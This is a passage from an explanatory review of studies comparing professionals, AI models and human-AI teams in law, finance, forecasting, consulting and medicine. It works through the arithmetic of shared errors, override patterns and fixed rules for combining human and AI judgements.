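The randomised trials in law have used students instead of practising lawyers. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 students completed realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a complaint or a contract, with or without GPT-4. Graders didn't know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

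Newer tools had a clearer effect on quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) compared work done without AI to work done with o1-preview, an early version of o1, or Vincent, a legal research program. Vincent uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning that it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. Each of 127 students did six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations (Michigan Law, 2025).

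Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. The analysis had more depth with o1-preview, but it also contained some invented material. Invented material was about as rare with Vincent as in work done without AI. A law firm choosing between the tools would therefore have to weigh deeper analysis against the time spent checking sources, a trade-off that may not show in a single quality score.

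Neither trial included an arm in which AI worked alone. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the newer trial's researchers, argues that the right benchmark is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it, not how well AI performs unaided. That is reasonable as long as a lawyer must sign off on the work anyway, but that comparison doesn't show whether a lawyer's revisions improve an AI's draft or make it worse.

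An earlier experiment suggests that this worry is realistic. Choi and Schwarcz, in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law exams with and without GPT-4 and then had GPT-4 take the exams alone. Access to the model helped students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with essays. GPT-4's own results were mediocre with basic prompts, but with the best prompts it outperformed the average student, whether or not the student had access to it. An exam, though, doesn't require anyone to find out what a client wants.

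The evidence in law still comes mainly from students. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a follow-up study that Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz released in April 2026, again tested law students, about 100 of them, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Experienced lawyers might gain less from AI because they need less help, or more because they can spot a wrong citation.

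### Stock analysts and forecasters

In finance, Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024) found synergy in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, though they did not have analysts work with an AI. They trained machine-learning models to predict share prices from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, then compared the predictions with target prices that professional analysts had published over many years. The "AI analyst" was more accurate than the human in about 54.5% of the comparisons. It did better when there was a lot of public information to process, while humans did better when a forecast depended on institutional knowledge, for example with companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets such as patents.

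The combined arm added the analysts' forecasts to the model's data. It was more accurate than either the analysts or the AI alone, and it made fewer extreme errors. The study had all three arms, but an algorithm combined the forecasts and no analyst saw the AI's prediction. The result therefore shows that the analysts knew something the AI didn't, but not that they could have produced the same improvement by reading the AI's forecast and adjusting their own, which is how most advisory teams work.

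Synergy probably appeared here and not in the medical trials for two reasons. The humans and the AI were close in accuracy, which was also associated with better team results in the pooled data. And the statistical model could learn from past outcomes how much weight to give each forecast, whereas Goh's doctors had an hour and no feedback. The gain might shrink if analysts began to use the same AI, because their forecasts would then contain less independent information.

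General forecasting allows an unusually clean comparison of humans and AI, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and events later settle them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. In the summer 2026 round, which Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring round was similarly close, but a year before it the professionals had led by 20 points. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines earlier Metaculus results, still put the professionals ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) used a different set of questions and reached a similar conclusion to Wilson's. It compared AI with "superforecasters", people who have a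 record of exceptional accuracy.

These comparisons didn't test people and AI working together, but an older experiment by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, did. Its 991 participants answered forecasting questions with help from a chatbot. Those who had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, whose weaker chatbot gave no numerical forecasts. AI alone was not one of the randomly assigned conditions, so the experiment shows augmentation but doesn't test for synergy. Now that bots and professionals perform equally well, a mixed team would be worth testing, especially if the two make different mistakes.

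### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known consulting experiment found both a large benefit and a large loss from the same model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

Some of the consultants worked through 18 tasks to develop and market an idea for a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on a preliminary task improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

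The other consultants had to recommend which brand a company should invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The numbers pointed to the wrong answer unless the reader noticed details in the notes. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants found the right answer without AI, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a brief introduction to prompting. The introduction apparently didn't teach people when to distrust GPT-4, and may have made them more confident in its answers.

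This is over-reliance by professionals on a realistic task. A client would find it hard to detect, since graders rated the recommendations of consultants with AI as better written and argued, whether or not they were correct. The researchers deliberately picked a problem that would mislead the model, so the loss shows what can happen when an AI is confidently wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting. The experiment also had no proper AI-alone arm, so the gains on the shoe task are evidence of augmentation only.

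In a later experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This suggests that AI can supply part of what a colleague contributes, but the study again didn't test AI alone.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared AI with experienced professionals on realistic work from 44 occupations, but didn't test the two working together. Graders didn't know whether a professional or an AI had done the work. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

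### Which results have newer models overtaken?

The finding that GPT-4 had a small and inconsistent effect on the quality of legal work was already out of date when Schwarcz and colleagues tested o1-preview. That test ran in October and early November 2024, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, so its figures for speed and quality probably understate what current tools can do. Professional forecasters no longer have a clear lead over bots. Doctors with GPT-4 matched GPT-4 alone on management decisions only because GPT-4 was weak at them, as o1's higher score on the same cases shows. The consulting problem that misled GPT-4 may be easy for a current model, though other problems could mislead it in the same way.

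In the study's data, much of this progress comes from stronger underlying models, and the panel of agents added a further gain. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies, and Sizov reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. A hospital can therefore expect its AI's performance to change whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the rest of the team stays the same.

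It is less clear whether newer models have changed how well people use AI. In Bean's study, the models named a relevant condition in almost 95% of cases when given the full description, so more medical knowledge could have added only a few points. A model that asked better questions could have helped much more. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 scored 92%, but most of that advantage didn't carry over to the doctors' answers. A more accurate model doesn't fix this by itself, although one that presents its advice more clearly might.

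There is hardly any evidence on whether a professional with a 2026 model does better or worse than that model alone. Every study described here that compared people alone, a language model alone and the two together used GPT-4, GPT-4o or a model of similar age. In medicine and forecasting, studies of newer models usually don't test the two together, and in law they usually don't test the AI alone. There is good evidence that AI alone has become much stronger, and some evidence that it helps professionals more than it used to.

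The fields also differ in how performance can be measured. Forecasts and share-price predictions can be checked against what happened, and a later test can often confirm a diagnosis. Treatment plans, legal memos and consulting reports depend on graders, who may reward fluent or lengthy work, which AI produces easily. The large gains in law and consulting are therefore harder to interpret than a change in forecasting accuracy. Without a record of outcomes, it is also harder to learn how much weight each of two opinions deserves and combine them by formula, as Cao and colleagues did with share prices.

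## Can a team's accuracy be calculated from its members' accuracy?

A team's accuracy can't be calculated from its members' accuracy alone. If an expert gets 80% of cases right and an AI gets 85% right, the team's accuracy also depends on how often both are wrong about the same cases and whose answer prevails when they disagree. On 100 yes-or-no questions, this team could get anywhere from 65 to 100 right.

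### How often both are wrong

Suppose the expert and the AI separately judge whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture, and the team then adopts one of their answers for each scan. The team can be right on a scan only if at least one of them is. The table shows three ways the expert's 20 errors and the AI's 15 could overlap.

| | Expert shares all the AI's errors | Errors are independent | No shared errors |
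|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Only the expert right | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Only the AI right | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Neither right | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest possible team score | 85 | 97 | 100 |

Errors are independent if the AI is right 85% of the time whether or not the expert is right. Both are then right in 0.80 × 0.85 × 100 = 68 cases. Even if errors are not independent, the team's highest possible score is the AI's 85 plus the number of cases that only the expert gets right. If there are no such cases, the team cannot beat the AI by choosing between the two answers.

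A team's accuracy can't be calculated from its members' accuracy alone, because it also depends on how much their errors overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of two models that are both 90% accurate. One makes its mistakes on cases that clinicians also get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. Upgrading an AI can therefore make it a worse partner. Suppose a hospital's expert gets 80 of 100 cases right and its AI gets 85 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 3 cases, so the highest possible team score is 97. If the hospital switches to an AI that gets 90 cases right, but whose 10 errors all fall among the expert's 20, the highest possible team score drops to 90.

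An expert and an AI can make the same errors more often than independence would predict, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 50 of the 100 scans are sharp and 50 are blurred. The expert misjudges 2 of the sharp scans and 18 of the blurred ones, and the AI misjudges 1 and 14. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will both misjudge about five scans, rather than the three expected if their errors were independent across all 100. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment with a similar result, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

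Two recent studies counted how often humans and an AI were right about the same items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the most common answer among three people with the language model Sonnet's answer on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority vote of senior experts with the judgments of a specially trained AI on 89 pitches for management research.

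| | Safety questions | Research pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 62.5% | 41.6% |
| AI right | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Only the humans right | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| Only the AI right | 15.5% | 36.0% |
| Neither right | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| Neither right, if errors were independent | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Highest possible team score | 78.0% | 77.5% |

On the safety questions, the humans and the AI shared about 1.7 times as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent. On the research pitches, their errors were close to independent. Both pairs could have beaten their better member by more than 12 points, but only if someone always knew which answer to pick. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to pick automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the humans and the AI were. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored on average 0.3 points below the better member.

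Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and an AI system err on the same cases before adopting the system. Clinicians would record a diagnosis, the AI would judge the same cases separately, and evaluators would mark both against a verified answer. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count. A reliable count needs many cases because shared errors are rare. The researchers suggest, for example, rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would have a 3% chance of passing an audit of 1,000 cases and a 60% chance with 20,000.

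### Who prevails when they disagree

If the errors in the fracture example are independent, the expert and the AI disagree on 29 scans. The AI is right on 17 of them and the expert on 12. They agree on the other 71, and are right on 68 of those and wrong on three.

Always siding with the AI gives 68 + 17 = 85 correct answers, and always siding with the expert gives 80. Settling disagreements by coin flip gives 82.5 on average, halfway between the two, regardless of how much their errors overlap. An expert can therefore improve by always following a more accurate AI, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out.

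The team beats the AI's score of 85 only if the expert's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones, because each correct override adds one point and each mistaken one subtracts one. Suppose the expert keeps their own answer in 10 of the 12 cases where only the expert is right, but also in 6 of the 17 where only the AI is right. The team then scores 85 + 10 − 6 = 89. If the expert keeps their own answer in all 12 but also in 14 of the 17, the team scores 85 + 12 − 14 = 83, which is worse than the AI alone even though the expert never gave up a correct answer.

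The expert has to be right in most overrides, but not in most disagreements. Here, the expert must be more than 1.4 times (17/12) as likely to override the AI when right as when wrong, a skill that varies between people. A larger overlap makes this harder. If only the expert is right in 5 cases and only the AI in 10, the expert must be more than twice as likely to override the AI when right. A second expert could settle the disagreements instead, which would bring the team to about 91 if that expert got 80% of the 29 right.

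### Human and algorithmic correction

Campagner and colleagues generalised this counting. They recorded whether the human's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations that they call *reliance patterns*. The table describes each pattern and shows how often it occurred in two of the seven clinical studies they analysed. In all seven, clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

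| Clinician | AI | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error corrected | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Mistaken switch to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
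| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared correct answer dropped | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared correct answer kept | 947 | 6,464 |

*Human correction* means that when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. *Algorithmic correction* means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the human is wrong more often than right.

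Theorem 1 applies to teams that always keep an answer on which the human and the AI agree. Such a team achieves synergy if and only if both kinds of correction hold. The reason is simple arithmetic:

- Team's score − AI's score = correct overrides − mistaken overrides
- Team's score − human's score = correct switches − mistaken switches

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. In the fracture example, the team that scored 89 had 10 correct overrides and 6 mistaken ones. It also had 11 correct switches and 2 mistaken ones, so its score can also be calculated as 80 + 11 − 2 = 89.

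If the AI is the more accurate member, only human correction needs checking (Proposition 2), because a team that beats the AI's 85 also beats the expert's 80. If the human is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking.

Real teams sometimes drop an answer that both members gave. Theorem 4 accounts for this with a net loss, which is the shared correct answers the team dropped minus the shared errors it corrected. Synergy occurs exactly when this net loss is smaller than both of the differences listed above.

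For knee MRI, the net loss was 11 − 1 = 10. Correct switches exceeded mistaken ones by 46 − 21 = 25, more than the net loss, so the radiologists' accuracy rose from 76.3% on their first answers to 77.3%. But mistaken overrides exceeded correct ones by 238 − 202 = 36, and the team was less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 80.2%.

In the colorectal study, reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose lesions from video clips. They overrode the AI correctly 703 more times than mistakenly, and switched to its answer correctly 287 more times than mistakenly. They also corrected errors they shared with the AI 72 more times than they abandoned correct answers they shared with it, perhaps partly because they were considering the case a second time.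 Their final accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 76.9% for their first answers and 72.9% for the AI.

The knee team failed even though it had more to gain. The radiologist, the AI or both were right in 94.6% of its readings, compared with 87.0% in the colorectal study.

The theorems are exact, but they can't be used to forecast how a new team will perform. Counting the overrides and switches requires the team's final decisions, and anyone who has those can calculate its accuracy directly. The counts are more useful for finding out why a team fell short. The knee team fell short mainly because of mistaken overrides, so persuading its radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have lowered its accuracy further.

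### Is there a dominance trap?

Three of the seven studies showed synergy.

| Study | AI system | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides: correct / mistaken | Switches: correct / mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
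| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

Algorithmic correction held in every study, but human correction failed in the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues attribute this pattern, the dominance trap mentioned earlier, to people relying too much on a stronger AI.

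The pattern is clear, but the counts don't support this explanation well. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 91% of the cases where only they were right, but switched in just 16% of the cases where only the AI was right. In the other three failures, clinicians kept 85% or 86% of their correct answers and switched in 34% to 41% of the cases where they should have. These clinicians mostly relied on the AI too little. If the knee radiologists had switched in a third of the cases where only the AI was right, with everything else unchanged, the team would have beaten the AI.

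A simpler explanation is that stubbornness loses more correct answers when the AI is better, because the AI is then right in more of the disagreements. The ulcerative colitis study fits this. Its clinicians also switched in only 34% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, yet they achieved synergy because they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

Seven studies are too few to settle the question, especially since five of them, including all four failures, used a simulated AI. Researchers who simulate an AI decide which cases it gets wrong, so the overlap between its errors and the clinicians' depends partly on the study's design. Both real tools produced synergy, but both were less accurate than the clinicians, and the 9-point gain on spinal X-rays comes from a study with only 12 images.

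### What a fixed rule cannot guarantee

An organisation might try to avoid these difficulties by combining the two judgements with a formula. Two earlier mathematical results show how well this can work when the formula doesn't use past cases.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied teams whose members do better on some types of case than on others. In their invented example, a doctor and an algorithm rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and patients are split equally between two types. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50, but the team's error ranges from 0.45 to 0.79.

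| | Doctor's error (type 1 / type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1 / type 2) | Weight on the doctor (type 1 / type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 90% / 10% | 0.79 |
| Scenario 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 25% / 75% | 0.53 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 25% / 75% | 0.45 |

The first team does worse than either member because it relies on the doctor for patients the algorithm judges better, and on the algorithm for patients the doctor judges better. The second team relies on the right member more often, but its members are too similar for it to beat the algorithm alone. Only the third team does better than both of its members.

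In this model, a team that gives the doctor the same weight on every type of case can never achieve synergy, because its error is a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50. Synergy is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. But the doctor and the algorithm can achieve synergy even if they find the same patients difficult. In another example, both do worse on type 1 patients than on type 2, though the doctor is far better than the algorithm on type 2, and the team's error is again 0.45.

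In the model, synergy also leaves some patients worse off than if they had seen the doctor alone. In scenario 3, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The algorithm could benefit every type of patient only if it were better than the doctor on every type, which would rule out synergy.

Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each type of case lies between the errors of its two members. That makes sense when a team chooses between answers, but averaging numerical estimates can cancel out some of the error. If a house is worth £500,000, the expert says £540,000 and the AI says £480,000, the average is £510,000, which is closer than either estimate.

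How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 1 when they always rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters are equally accurate and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between the two sets of errors is ρ, the errors of their average have a standard deviation of σ√((1 + ρ)/2). When the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces the standard deviation by 29%.

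Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.22 between human and GPT-5 errors in predicting the results of survey experiments, and 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions. If the human and the model were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error by 22% in the first case and 1% in the second. Prompts meant to make the model think differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts.

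In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied teams whose two members each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". They assumed that both members are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that "yes" is correct in 80% of the cases where a member gives it a probability of 80%. Even so, no fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate member, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

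The method of their proof yields a small example. The team averages the two probabilities and answers "yes" if the result is above 50%.

| Number of cases | Correct answer | Expert's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | 80% | 30% | Yes (wrong) |
| 28 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 100% | 30% | Yes |
| 7 | No | 30% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
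| 28 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 100% | Yes |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the expert gives "yes" a probability of 80% in 35 cases, and "yes" is correct in 28 of them. Working alone, the expert and the AI would each make 10 errors in the 76 cases. The team makes 14, because whenever one member says 80% and the other 30%, the correct answer is "no". Neither member's probabilities show this, but a record of past cases would.

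The theorem allows one exception. Following a calibrated member is always safe when that member is completely certain, though being 95% sure isn't enough for a guarantee. One workable arrangement is therefore to let either the expert or the AI decide and have the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

Averaging or majority voting may still work in most cases despite this result, but these rules need further support. According to Peng and colleagues, that support comes either from the members' errors being independent or from the team having learned from past cases when to believe whom. Their theorem covers only questions with two possible answers, scored by the percentage correct. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, averaging never does worse than the less accurate member.

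### Where useful differences come from

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace useful differences between humans and AI to their information and skills. A radiologist may have spoken to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. Even when both work from the same scan, the AI may detect small variations in the image that the radiologist misses, while the radiologist may better understand what caused them.

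They tested each source in a separate experiment. In the first, people estimated house prices with help from an AI trained on tables of data, and could also see a photograph of the house. In the second, people classified images with help from AI models whose strengths differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference increased the potential for synergy and the synergy teams achieved.

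A person can be a better partner for an AI than another AI would be, partly because their skills differ. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model of combining human and machine classifications that accounts for how confident each is. The model implies conditions under which a human and an AI do better together than several humans or several AIs. A less accurate partner can be the better choice if its errors are different enough. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models and estimates the correlation between human and machine judgements from data, since it can't be calculated from individual accuracy.

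Some evidence suggests that human and AI errors do differ in this way. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' than from one another's. On the safety questions that Shi, Christ and colleagues held back for testing, someone who always picked the right source would have scored 78% to 79% when choosing between humans and one AI, but only 75% when choosing between two AIs.

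A team that only chooses between its members' answers can also miss something that neither member could work out alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish information that only one member has, information that both have, and information that emerges only when the two combine their knowledge. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who have a certain gene and also take a second medicine. If the doctor knows only about the medicine and the AI knows only about the gene, both may approve the drug. No rule for choosing between their answers would then catch the mistake, so they would have to share what they know.

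When an expert and an AI have the same information, the expert can easily count it twice. A doctor who suspects a disease because of a blood test may feel more certain when the AI agrees, without realising that the AI relied on the same test. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, even a weak AI helps when the two share little information. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the expert's decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. When they share a lot, one of them working alone always does better than the two together. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and experts don't get better at using it.

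## Do the best experts and the best models make the best teams?

Better experts and better models usually make better teams, but the improvement is often smaller than their separate scores suggest. An organisation could still use those scores to predict roughly which teams will do well. The more closely individual and joint performance are related, the more useful that prediction is. Psychologists were already disputing how close this relationship is in human groups before language models arrived.

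### Collective intelligence in human groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as thinking up uses for a brick, planning a shopping trip and typing a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. Woolley and colleagues called the common factor behind these scores *collective intelligence*.

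The factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, according to a summary in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025). It also predicted how well groups later did at computer checkers (a correlation of 0.52) and an architectural design task (0.28). Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only about 0.15, which suggests that putting the most intelligent people together is a poor way to build an intelligent group. Groups did better if their members took turns evenly in conversation and were good at reading other people's emotions.

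*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the collective intelligence factor succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. In the pooled data, collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate group tasks, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. But the IQ figure comes from only 366 groups, and earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

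A team that included two of the original researchers replied. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, announced that how groups collaborated was about twice as important as individual skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a further analysis of 22 studies, divided the factor into memory, attention and reasoning.

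The larger dataset addresses the concern about small studies, but not the one about independence. *High-performing teams*, a later study, again found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, and it also found none between collective intelligence and skill at reading emotions. It cites a correlation of 0.31 between members' average intelligence and group performance.

Some of the conflict may come from the choice of tasks. Blanchard and colleagues point out that typing together or negotiating a shopping trip isn't a typical test of intelligence, and that individual intelligence tends to matter more when a problem has one correct answer. So it should matter more for a diagnosis than for helping a client choose between competing goals. Even a correlation of 0.31, one of the higher estimates, accounts for only about 10% of the variation between groups.

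### Is working with AI a separate skill?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked a similar question about individuals who use AI. They analysed 667 people's answers to reasoning problems, with and without AI, and separately estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. The second is called *collaborative ability*.

They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

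1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1, and a person has an ability of 0 alone and 1 with AI. Their chance of a correct answer is 27% alone and 50% with AI. If scores weren't adjusted for question difficulty, someone who happened to get easy questions while using the AI would look like a good collaborator.

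Riedl and Weidmann report that people scored on average 29 percentage points higher with OpenAI's GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. They call these gains synergy, but gains over people working alone are augmentation.

Riedl and Rosas report that a statistical model with two separate abilities predicted answers better than a model with one, and the difference was about five times its standard error. This is strong evidence that the two abilities are distinguishable, but they could still be closely related, as height and weight are.

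People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the ones it could solve (a correlation of 0.80). Copying the AI wouldn't produce this pattern. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the interaction generated something neither the person nor the AI had alone. A more modest explanation is that an AI can get the final answer wrong but still supply a useful step or prompt a person to think again.

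Good collaborators seem to be distinguished by *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people with more of it did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. For example, someone who realises that the AI lacks a relevant fact can supply it. Riedl and Rosas add that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the AI, but the interval around that estimate (−0.84 to 0.70) includes both a sizeable loss and a sizeable benefit.

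This fits part of the research on human groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that members' average theory of mind predicted collective intelligence both online and face to face. The study measured theory of mind by asking people to identify emotions from photographs of eyes, a test that Blanchard and colleagues warn partly measures vocabulary.

It is less clear that the finding applies to advisers. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gives the best picture of such an experiment. It used the same two AI models and may be the source of the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. Each question was complete and had one right answer, whereas an adviser often has to work out what the question is from a client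 who may leave out something important. The workers also had no professional training in the subjects, so they were more like patients using a chatbot than doctors using one. In pilot tests, workers tended to accept the AI's first answer to college mathematics questions without much discussion.

### A forecasting pilot

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied forecasting, a task closer to professional judgement. The main part of this pilot involved 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but each entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models. The questions were about economics, business and international relations, and came from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events.

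Ming scored forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 on the table's scale of 0 to 100. Always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
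| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| People who used AI to check a guess ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 | – |
| Betting market | – | 3.5 | – |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 for people without it, but their results varied widely. The Validators did worse than people without AI, and worse than they would have done by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes describe them as using the model to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it. The Automators didn't copy the AI faithfully, because even the weakest model had an error of only 7.1.

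These differences are preliminary. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, from records of how they had worked, and doesn't report whether the sorting was blind to their accuracy. There were only nine Validators and nine Cyborgs. People discussed their forecasts in teams of three, so each group of nine could have come from as few as three teams, but the analysis treats its members as independent. Each team also drew its own ten questions from a pool of 30, so some teams may have had easier ones. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but their average error was slightly higher than the market's. Their lead over the average AI model was inconclusive (p = 0.06).

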